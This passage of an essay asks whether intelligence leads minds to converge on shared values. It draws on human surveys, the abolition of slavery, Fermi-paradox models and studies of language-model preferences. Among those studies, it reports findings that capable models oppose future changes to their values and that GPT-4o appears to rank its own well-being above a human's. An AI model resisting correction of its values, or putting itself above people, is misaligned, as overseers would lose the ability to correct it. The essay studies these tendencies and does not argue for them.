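| Question | Countries | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | Grew |
| Should children learn obedience? | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | Grew |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | Grew |
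| Should children learn responsibility? | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | Shrank |

Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster, so the gap between them grew. Talhelm argues that modernisation acts like water on a seed, helping each culture grow in its own way. He cites the question about responsibility as support, but the two places ended up much closer together on that question than they began.

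His other main evidence comes from China, where provinces that traditionally grew rice tend to be more collectivist than those that grew wheat. Between 1982 and 2020, income per person rose about a hundredfold, and the correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. China has only about thirty provinces, so part of this rise could be chance.

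Forty years of divergence could also be an early stage of convergence. If ten countries all score 0.1 on some question and five of them move to 0.7, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3. It returns to 0 if the other five follow a generation later. People in nearly every country used to condemn homosexuality, so the first countries to become more accepting were bound to increase the spread. If the divergence is only an early stage, poorer countries should have started to catch up as they grew richer. South America has moved in the same direction as Europe, but average scores in Asia and Africa have stayed about level on the questions that diverged most.

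Jackson and Medvedev found that wealth went with more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. They also found that neighbouring countries have become more alike, which suggests that people learn values from those around them. They cite research in which better-educated people around the world were culturally closer to the United States. These people may have reached their values by reasoning, or they may also have learned them from others, at schools that taught Western ideas.

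More recent evidence points partly the other way. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate various everyday behaviours are in places such as an office or a park. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, people were generally more permissive but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The societies seem to be moving in a shared direction, though they still differ.

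The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026. If growing wealth leads to emancipative values after a delay, the new answers from Asia should begin to show it.

### The end of slavery

Surveys cover only four decades, and the most impressive moral change, the abolition of slavery, is older. In 1780, slavery was legal in most of the world. In 1888, Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it, and in 1981, Mauritania became the last in the world. Slavery continues illegally, but no government now defends it in principle. Someone who believes that reflection leads to convergence could say that people thought about slavery long enough to see that it was wrong.

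Some people did change their minds this way. John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", became a Christian in 1748 but commanded slave ships until 1754. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning the trade and his own part in it. Abolitionists also argued from principles their opponents already held. For example, they asked American slaveholders how they could demand liberty for themselves and deny it to others.

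The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies had become less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. Drescher's case seems stronger, so economic interest can't fully explain abolition.

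Power matters more than Williams's critics sometimes allow. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. Most slaveholders in the American South never accepted the case against slavery, and lost their slaves because the Confederacy was defeated in the Civil War. The Sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market in 1873 after Britain threatened a naval blockade. Other governments abolished slavery to follow the example of countries they wanted to be accepted by. Later generations in these places may sincerely believe that slavery is wrong, but they grew up in societies where almost everyone already thought so.

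Slavery is also a better example of independent convergence than its abolition is. People in both the Americas and Eurasia kept slaves long before Columbus connected the two. The abolition movement that succeeded began in a few countries around the North Atlantic whose people read one another's books, and spread from there. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9, but withdrew the ban three years later. Several independent bans that lasted would be much stronger evidence that reflection leads to abolition.

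Supporters of moral progress often describe abolition as part of a wider change, in which people extend concern from their own group to foreigners, other races and animals. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries now have broader ones. Yet people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after lives in cramped sheds. Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work for it less than sixty years after Brazil freed its last slaves. Concern has also narrowed in some ways. People in many societies used to believe they owed a great deal to their ancestors, and Fedorov would have thought our neglect of them a moral disaster.

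I think reflection probably helped end slavery, but it worked on people who could already feel sympathy and resentment, and who knew what it was like to want to be free. Because humans are one species, even societies that never met have brains with a common origin. People in the Americas and Eurasia separately invented farming, cities, empires and writing after more than ten thousand years apart. That is evidence of what human minds tend to do, but much weaker evidence of what a machine or an alien would do. For evidence about minds with a separate origin, we have to look further away.

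### Why an empty sky is weak evidence

If every intelligence wanted to grow physically, we might expect to see signs of one that had. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, a puzzle now known as the Fermi paradox. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies found no civilisation using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight.

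Silence would be strong evidence against universal growth if we knew that there were many civilisations, but we don't know that. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses as facts. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. The result often suggests that the galaxy should be full of life.

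The average number of civilisations per galaxy can be high even when many galaxies are empty. If half of all galaxies had 200 civilisations and the other half had none, the average would be 100, but we would have an even chance of living in an empty one. Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of a civilisation at any given star. If every factor is 0.1, the middle of its range, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and almost no chance of having none. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

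The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty and found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before counting the silence of the sky as evidence. With the most optimistic published estimate for every factor except the origin of life, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was still 41 percent.

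We can use that last figure to estimate how much the silence should change our minds. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views, that every civilisation spreads visibly and that none does. A silent galaxy has about a 41 percent chance if they all spread, and is certain if none does. The silence is therefore real but modest evidence against the first view, and should lower this person's confidence in it from 50 percent to about 29 percent.

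Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence mainly gives us more reason to think life is rare. It also doesn't show that intelligent beings destroy themselves.

### Civilisations that expand

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues go further and argue that the universe may already contain many expanding civilisations that we can't see. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) starts with the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. The paper assumes that life has to pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. With six such steps, the chance of completing them all grows with the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, which suggests that most civilisations should appear far in the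 future.

Hanson and colleagues argue that humanity is early because expanding civilisations will later take over the universe, leaving no room for newcomers. A species like ours could only arise before then. The researchers estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

We might not see an expanding civilisation coming, because it would travel almost as fast as its own light. If a civilisation a billion light years away started to expand toward us at 90 percent of the speed of light, its light would reach us after a billion years and its ships only about 110 million years later, ignoring the expansion of space. If it expanded at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to notice it. If most civilisations expand very fast, most species that look at the sky before they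 are overrun will see nothing unusual.

These estimates depend on the model being right. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be unsuitable for complex life. If so, we are less early than we seem. Hanson and colleagues consider this and doubt it, but nobody has examined enough of these planets to settle the question.

The model also doesn't require minds to value growth. Hanson and colleagues write that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to their argument. If one civilisation in a thousand expands and the rest stay at home, the expanding one will eventually control nearly everything. This convergence by selection would make it look as if intelligent species valued growth, even if 99.9 percent of them didn't.

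If every civilisation wanted to grow, the silence nearby would be harder to explain, unless civilisations were extremely rare. According to Hanson and colleagues, we should expect that our galaxy has ever had another quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in ten thousand civilisations goes on to expand.

Growth may also have physical limits. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that we see nobody because civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. Such growth certainly can't last long. If our energy use grew by 2 percent a year, we would need the entire output of the galaxy's stars in less than 3,000 years, and even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. But a civilisation that grew slowly could still settle the galaxy within a hundred million years, so growth would have to stop altogether to explain the silence.

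Other civilisations may also have expanded in ways we would miss. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that the silence is evidence against civilisations that visibly use the energy of whole galaxies, but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly.

### Minds that turn inward

In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argues that civilisations grow by moving their activity into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms, much as engineers have improved computers by shrinking transistors, and eventually live in something like a black hole. He thinks all sufficiently advanced civilisations take this path, and that this is why we haven't detected any.

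Intelligence would then converge on growing more complex without expanding its territory. Smart's reason for expecting this mainly concerns the means to a goal rather than the goal itself, since a smaller computer can exchange signals between its parts faster. A machine that wanted to calculate digits of pi would have the same reason to become smaller. But it would also have a reason to collect matter from other stars, because two dense computers can do more than one.

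Smart expects civilisations to become undetectable soon after they develop machines more intelligent than themselves, so radio signals from a young one should stop abruptly. Older civilisations should be more common toward the inner part of the galaxy's habitable region, so he predicts we will find fewer planets with signs of life there. Astronomers could look for this pattern if they found thousands of planets with life, but they haven't confirmed one beyond Earth. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as exploding stars, which are more frequent near the centre. A signal that stopped could also have come from a civilisation that destroyed itself or changed its equipment.

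Smart's proposal also requires every civilisation to turn inward. If 99 percent did, the remaining 1 percent could still fill the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues raise this objection to all explanations of the silence that depend on every civilisation behaving the same way. Unless Smart can show that physics forces all civilisations inward, his proposal explains the silence less well than the possibility that hardly any other civilisations exist.

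### Norms among civilisations that never meet

Civilisations too far apart to see one another might still behave alike. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that the universe as a whole probably contains very powerful beings, which he calls the "cosmic host". They might be superintelligences, advanced civilisations, gods, or people running a simulation we live in. His argument doesn't require any of them to be nearby, because an infinite universe would almost certainly contain advanced civilisations somewhere.

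Bostrom thinks such beings might share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions. He allows that this could happen through a kind of convergence he is famous for doubting, in which advanced societies are drawn to the same values once they can redesign themselves. He adds that our failure to converge so far is not strong evidence against this, since future technology will change our circumstances so much. He also raises the odd possibility that AIs that don't turn out as their makers intended might nearly all end up with the same goal. He gives little argument for these possibilities.

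Alternatively, beings with different goals might coordinate. They can trade, threaten and make agreements if they can meet, as people do. Even without meeting, each may try to predict what the others would do and take that into account.

Suppose one civilisation wants as many forests as possible anywhere in the universe, and another, forever out of its reach, wants as much music as possible. Each has 100 planets, of which 10 are useless for its own goal but ideal for the other's. If they ignore each other, each goal gets 90 planets. If each civilisation uses the equivalent of one planet to prepare its spare ten for the other's goal, each goal gets 99. They can't make an agreement or check whether the other has cooperated. But if the music lovers can predict that the forest lovers will cooperate only with civilisations that would do the same, they have some reason to be a civilisation that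 cooperates.

Many philosophers would say this is a mistake, because the forest lovers are too far away to be affected by what the music lovers do. Whatever the forest lovers do, the music lovers save a planet by doing nothing, and might get 100 planets' worth instead of 99. Others reply that civilisations which reason like this will predictably get only 90. For cosmic norms of this kind to exist, enough powerful minds would have to accept that reply. They would also have to predict the choices of beings they have never observed, which is much harder than predicting a neighbour.

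Neither civilisation in this example changes its final goal. The forest lovers build concert halls for the same reason that Bostrom's nurse and gambler file tax returns, and would stop if building them no longer got them forests. Someone surveying the universe might find every civilisation following the same rules, but the agreement would come from bargaining and influence.

The rules would depend on who had the power to bargain. Bostrom asks whether each civilisation might get an equal vote, or votes in proportion to the energy it controls. Under the second rule, civilisations that grew fastest would have the most say even if few others admired growth. The host might also prefer newcomers who are easily satisfied. Bostrom thinks humans would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of a hundred, which would make us easier to live with than a machine that always wanted more.

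Bostrom concludes that we have reason to build superintelligent machines that respect such norms, and suggests that they would be better than us at working out what the norms are. But greater intelligence might also weaken the reason to obey. He notes that some of the self-interested reasons depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed mind may no longer have. For example, a civilisation that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has a reason to support rules that protect the weak, but it loses that reason once it discovers that it is the strongest.

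## What language models value and where they drift

Researchers can ask language models about their goals, which they can't do with a distant civilisation. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Rival companies build these models, and newer ones are usually more capable, so researchers can check whether models make more similar choices as they improve. If they do, the obvious explanation is Heylighen's, that models absorb values from human writing. Anyone who thinks intelligence itself makes goals converge needs evidence that this explanation can't account for.

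### Drawing values out of paired choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and put the options in both orders, because a model with no preference often answers "A" in either order.

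They then looked for one set of values that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome x has an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the gap equals the combined spread, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If it is twice the spread, the figure is about 98 percent.

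This fitted the larger models well. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 percent of the time.

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's values as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose one model gives a kayak, a horse and a parrot the values 2, −1 and −1, a second gives them 1, 0 and −1, and a third gives them −1, −1 and 2. The first two models have a similarity of 0.87, because both give the kayak the highest value. The first and third have a similarity of −0.5.

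Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had values more similar to one another. They call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from overlapping training text.

Part of the rise could also come from measurement error. Suppose two weak models have the same values but often misread the questions, so that random error makes up half the variation in their results. Their measured similarity will be about 0.5. If two stronger models also share the same values, but error makes up a tenth of the variation in their results, their measured similarity will be about 0.9. Measured similarity would then rise with capability even though the stronger models' values are no more alike.

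Some of the values were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Most models also had similar, generally left-leaning political views.

The results on power and self-protection are more relevant to convergence. On average, models somewhat favoured outcomes in which an AI gained power without force, but this preference didn't grow with capability. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force and to future changes in their values. Bostrom would predict the second result, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

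Another result suggests that the models learned some of their habits from people. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later. The more capable the model, the better its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern also found in humans. Someone who discounts this way might take $1,000 today over $1,100 in a month, but prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, then change her mind when the year is up. An ideal planner wouldn't do this, so human writing explains the pattern better than general intelligence does.

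### Whether the values hold still

The question about saving lives leaves out what happens to the people in the other option, so a model might be judging which piece of news is better rather than choosing who dies. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with wording that made the deaths explicit. With the original wording, the model appeared to value one atheist's life as much as 5.9 Christian lives, and one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives. With the new wording, those figures fell to 1.4 and 1.7.

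Mazeika and colleagues had tested their own rankings by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels on the options and putting the questions after long passages of code. The rankings hardly changed. But the model's task stayed the same in all these checks, and people often express different values in a school essay than in an argument online.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the values of five models change with the setting. The models made choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no setting. In one experiment, they ranked 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes". All five ranked poorer southern countries higher when writing a video script, and richer northern ones higher when they had no setting. In another, they chose between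 50 outcomes. The broad order of their values stayed the same across settings, but the rate at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most changeable. It ranked countries differently in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, whereas a small Llama model did so in 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if greater intelligence led to fixed values. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such preferences as measurements taken in a particular context.

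Another criticism is of the assumption that a model has one ranking and sometimes departs from it at random. Suppose a model chooses pie over cake 80 percent of the time and cake over fruit 70 percent of the time. If it has one ranking and its choices are equally noisy for every food, it should choose pie over fruit at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested, and concludes that several rankings explain the choices better than one. This damages Mazeika and colleagues' account less than it seems to, because their formula lets noise differ between outcomes. If choices about fruit were much noisier than choices about cake, a model with a single ranking could choose pie over fruit only 75 percent of the time.

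The basic finding has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method to seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. A single ranking predicted 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back. But as the title suggests, a model may rank an outcome highly without working harder to bring it about.

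These models have fairly consistent preferences within one setting, and their broad priorities carry over to other settings. That is enough for rough comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that a model has a final goal, which would have to guide what the model does even when pursuing it requires giving up other things.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Paired choices show what a model prefers at one moment, but researchers have to observe it for longer to see how its behavior changes. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes experiments in which researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked.

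In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and became more spiritual and poetic. By the thirtieth turn, most were writing about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often in emojis or Sanskrit, and some sent blank messages to represent silence. Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "love" appeared in 95 percent of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

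Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had found no other state like it. The model also reached it within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated safety tests, even though the tests gave it specific tasks, some of them harmful. The term "attractor" is reasonable because conversations on very different subjects ended the same way. But all of them involved Claude, so they show where Claude's conversations tend to go and little about minds that began with other values.

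When the copies could end the conversation, they usually stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not yet reached the spiritual stage. If bliss had been a final goal of the model, it would have had a reason to continue.

Anthropic says the pattern emerged without intentional training, but the system card doesn't identify a cause. Jake Eaton, who interviewed two of the company's researchers, Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*, described it as "some sort of feedback loop", which is plausible. If each message is 10 percent more effusive than the one before, the conversation will be about twice as effusive after seven turns and about 17 times as effusive after thirty. This could happen even if neither copy had it as a goal.

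Feedback explains how a small tendency becomes a large one, but not why the tendency is toward gratitude. That may come from Claude's training as a warm and thoughtful assistant, and from what people have written about machine consciousness and Eastern religion. A model with a gruff manner might drift toward something different, just as the tanh rule's result depends on its starting value.

The pattern may also be fading. *Claude Opus 4*'s system card reports that earlier Claude models showed it too. But *Section 5*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this 2026 model showed less spiritual behaviour than its predecessors in automated tests. This is only indirect evidence, because the tests differ from free conversations between two copies of a model. Still, if a tendency weakens as models become more capable, all intelligence is unlikely to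 converge on it.

The blissful state would hardly count as a success for believers in growth. The conversations contain a lot of language about unity, which Goertzel links with joy. But thousands of identical spirals followed by silence are closer to the endless wave of pleasure he wanted to avoid than to a richer pattern of existence.

The same system card includes a result that seems to show a preference for freedom. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between pairs of tasks and carry out the one it preferred. Some of the options were to do nothing. The model preferred doing nothing to most of the harmful tasks, and it preferred tasks that let it respond however it liked to tasks with specific instructions. Anthropic suggests that this may mean it values autonomy. But the model also tended to prefer easier tasks, so it may have chosen the open-ended ones because they were easier.

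### Models with nothing to do

A conversation between two copies of a model doesn't show what the model would do alone. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading 2025 models a writable memory and a way to message a human operator. He told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times for ten cycles, and its notes from one cycle were the starting point for the next.

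Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups by behaviour. Some models set themselves projects, such as designing a piece of software. Others ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
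| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 studied how ants find food and invented a search method in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the method, then found four bugs in the program. Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and decided to try predicting something less specific. Claude Opus 4.1 began one run with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

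All 18 runs involved some kind of exploration or creation, but Szeider had partly supplied that goal, much as programmers did for the curious agents in video games. He described each model in its instructions as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so the runs are limited evidence for convergence. It would be fairer to give some models this instruction, tell others to rest, and leave the word "explore" out of a third group's instructions.

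The differences between models are harder to attribute to the instructions, because every model had the same ones. Both OpenAI models set themselves projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. Szeider also asked each model to rate all the runs, including its own, from 1 (no experience) to 10 (an inner life like a person's), and the models disagreed. GPT-5's average rating for its own runs was 1, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 8.3.

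No model asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after its session. This is weak evidence against Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will seek resources and resist being turned off. But the models had few tools, the runs were short, and nobody had given them a goal that more resources would serve. Szeider thinks the models' behaviour most probably comes from training on human writing.

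### Similar answers

Models may go in different directions when they have no task, but they often give similar answers to creative requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that these answers are similar enough to threaten human creativity. In its best-known example, the models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time supposedly fell into just two groups.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined the same example and found that the answers didn't form two groups. They also criticised the main comparison, which set answers to one question against answers to unrelated questions. Two poems about the sea will be more alike than a poem about the sea and some tax advice, even if very different people wrote them. When they used a stricter comparison, some similarity remained. Changing the instructions reliably made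 the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Part of the difficulty is knowing how alike people would be in the same position. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares the sentences that 18 models highlighted in 120 web documents with those that ordinary readers had highlighted for their own purposes. The agreement score was 0.093 for a typical pair of models and 0.040 for readers. The smallest models agreed with one another about as much as readers did.

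Agreement rose with the models' size, but most with how recent they were. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178. Newer models are usually more capable, so greater intelligence could be making them converge. But their developers have also had more time to copy one another's methods, and newer collections of web text contain more writing by earlier models.

### Similar pictures of the world

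A related claim is that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. A neural network converts each word, sentence or picture it receives into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In most networks, the lists for a cat and a dog are closer together than those for a cat and a teapot. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as language models and image models get larger, the distances between their representations become more alike. The researchers suggested that the models are moving toward one shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

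One way to measure the similarity is to take about a thousand texts and compare each text's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred by chance, so a much higher figure means they organise the texts similarly.

Critics have since narrowed the claim. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), only this neighbour test shows that better models have more similar representations, and researchers don't agree on what the models would be converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) retests the claim and offers an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the retest suggests that some of the apparent agreement is spurious, because larger representations leave more room for chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*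 (2026) accepts that the models share a lot of structure but rejects the idea that they are approaching an ultimate reality. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the models are similar to some degree, but much weaker support for the claim that they are converging on an ultimate reality.

Models with similar representations can still have different abilities. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared three types of network trained on the same text. Their representations were similar, but when tested on facts hidden in a long passage, one type retrieved 34.5 percent of them, another 5 percent and the third none. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gave 16 models 800 reasoning problems and found that their representations were most alike on the problems where their reasoning failed. The similarity collapsed once the models began to write their answers.

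Two systems can understand the world in the same way and still have different goals. Two chess players can understand a position equally well while each wants the other to lose, and a better understanding makes each more dangerous to the other. Correcting a model's predictions also need not change what it values. A model that represents cats as a kind of teapot will make bad predictions, and training will fix this, but a model can value teapots above cats and still predict accurately.

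The same network, with the same knowledge of the world, can produce very different sets of values. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer their questions as various American politicians would. The values it gave for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

### What could make models alike

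At least five things could make language models resemble one another: the text they learned from, similar later training, imitation of other models, feedback in long conversations, and intelligence itself.

Shared training text probably explains the models' human-like impatience and the similarity of their representations. But it can't easily explain why the models in Szeider's study behaved so differently, since all of them presumably learned from much of the same internet text.

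The differences seem to come largely from later training, which each company does in its own way. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens and trained a small model on about 10,000 of its choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 percent. If so little training can change a model's values that much, companies that all want a polite and harmless assistant will produce models with similar values, however intelligent the models are. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) fits this explanation. It compared models of different sizes in three families and found no consistent link between size and how readily a model accepted limits on human rights. The paper attributes the differences it did find to training data or later training.

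Imitation could explain why the newest models agree most. Developers sometimes train one model on another's answers, and a model can also pick up such answers from the web. How much this matters is hard to say, because most companies don't publish what they train on. Feedback applies only to long exchanges such as Claude's, so it can't explain why models give similar answers to a single question.

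The case for convergence depends on intelligence being what makes values similar, and the best evidence for this is that more capable models had more similar values. But those models had usually also been trained on more of the same text and received more of the same kind of later training, so the effects of capability and common origin are almost impossible to separate in a sample like this. Some results, such as the preference for non-coercive power, don't follow capability, which also suggests that capability isn't moving every value in the same direction. Intelligence may still have an effect, but the findings so far can be explained without one.

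### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models with different experience and different goals. One group might learn from English writing, a second from writing in another language with no translations, and a third only by acting in a simulated world, without seeing any human writing. In each group, the researchers would train some models to build a large and varied settlement, some to keep a garden exactly as it is, and some to collect blue stones. With three model sizes and four copies of each combination, they would need 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 models.

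The models would then develop alone for a long time. Each would choose its own projects, learn from the results and be free to rewrite its goal. They would receive no outside score. The researchers would keep every version of every model, because deleting the less successful ones would introduce selection. To measure the effect of selection, they could run a second set of models and delete the less successful versions. They could also let some models read each other's work or hold long conversations, and keep the rest apart.

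The third group couldn't answer written questions, so the researchers would have to measure every model's values by what it did in a simulated world, such as how many blue stones it would give up to enlarge its settlement. They would need to measure each model twice, because if a model's two results have a similarity of only 0.5, a similarity of 0.45 with another model is close to the most they could find.

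The explanations predict different results.

| Main cause of similarity | Models that should grow more alike |
|---|---|
| Shared text | Those that learned from the same source |
| Similar later training | Those trained toward the same goal |
| Imitation | Those that read one another's work |
| Feedback | Those that held long conversations |
| Intelligence itself | All of them, with the most capable changing furthest |

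Suppose models trained toward different goals begin with an average similarity of 0.1. If the similarity rose to 0.8 among models that had learned from English but stayed at 0.1 between the English group and the others, the cause would be common origin. If it rose to 0.8 across all three groups, including models that had never interacted, that would be much better evidence for convergence by reflection than anyone has now. The researchers would still need to check whether the shared goal was final. If the gardeners had started to build settlements, for example, the researchers could make settlements useless for protecting gardens and see whether the gardeners stopped building them.

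The simulated world could also bias the result. In a world with endless empty land and frequent storms, a large settlement would make almost any goal easier to achieve, and the models might all expand their settlements for that reason. The researchers would need several worlds, including some where growth brought no advantage. They should also use different types of network, since models of the same type start with something in common.

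If the models didn't converge, a believer in convergence could reply that they weren't intelligent enough. The three model sizes would help to test this reply, which would be less convincing if larger models kept their different goals as firmly as smaller ones did. Someone could still say that an even larger model would converge.
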